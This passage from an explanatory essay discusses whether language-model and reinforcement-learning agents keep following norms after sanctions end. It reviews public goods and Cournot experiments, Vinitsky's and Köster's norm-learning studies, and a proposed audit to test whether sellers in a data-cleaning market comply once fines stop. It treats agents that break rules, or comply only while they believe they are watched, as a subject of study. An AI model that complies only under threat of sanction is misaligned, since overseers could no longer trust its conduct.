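None of these experiments withdrew the sanctions partway through to see what the agents would do. *PAVE* (2026), a study of rule-breaking in societies of language-model agents, found the same gap in the work it reviewed. Among people, removing a sanction doesn't necessarily restore earlier behaviour, as the late parents in Haifa showed.

How long an agent can remember a sanction depends on its design. The experiments didn't change the language models' weights, so the agents could only learn from a fine or punishment through the text they received. In the public goods game, agents saw only the previous five rounds, so by round nine they could no longer see a punishment from round three. The Cournot firms kept written notes from one round to the next. A firm that had written down that specialising leads to fines might continue to comply after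 the notices stopped, at least until it specialised again and wasn't fined.

Reinforcement learners can retain norms they have learned, and earlier work explored how they might acquire them. In 2021, Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues designed agents that could see every sanction in their group. Each agent learned to classify behaviour as approved or disapproved, and had a built-in motive to punish what the group punished. Shared norms emerged without a central authority, and under some conditions they helped the group as a whole.

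Raphael Köster and colleagues showed in 2022 that even a pointless rule can help agents learn. Their simulated agents gathered berries, including a poisonous kind that made them ill only after a delay. The agents learned to avoid it better when others punished them for eating it, because the punishment came sooner than the illness. Banning a harmless berry as well improved the results further, because it gave the agents more practice enforcing rules. The finding applies to agents that learn together from scratch, so it doesn't justify adding pointless rules to a market whose sellers are already trained.

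The operator of the data-cleaning market could test whether compliance lasts by ending fines for a random group of sellers while still auditing everyone. It would need to tell those sellers that the fines had ended. Otherwise, the audits would show only how long they kept believing they could be fined, not whether they would comply without that threat. The audits would also have to be independent of the signals that trigger fines. The operator should limit the test to minor norms such as punctuality, because any leaks would harm clients.
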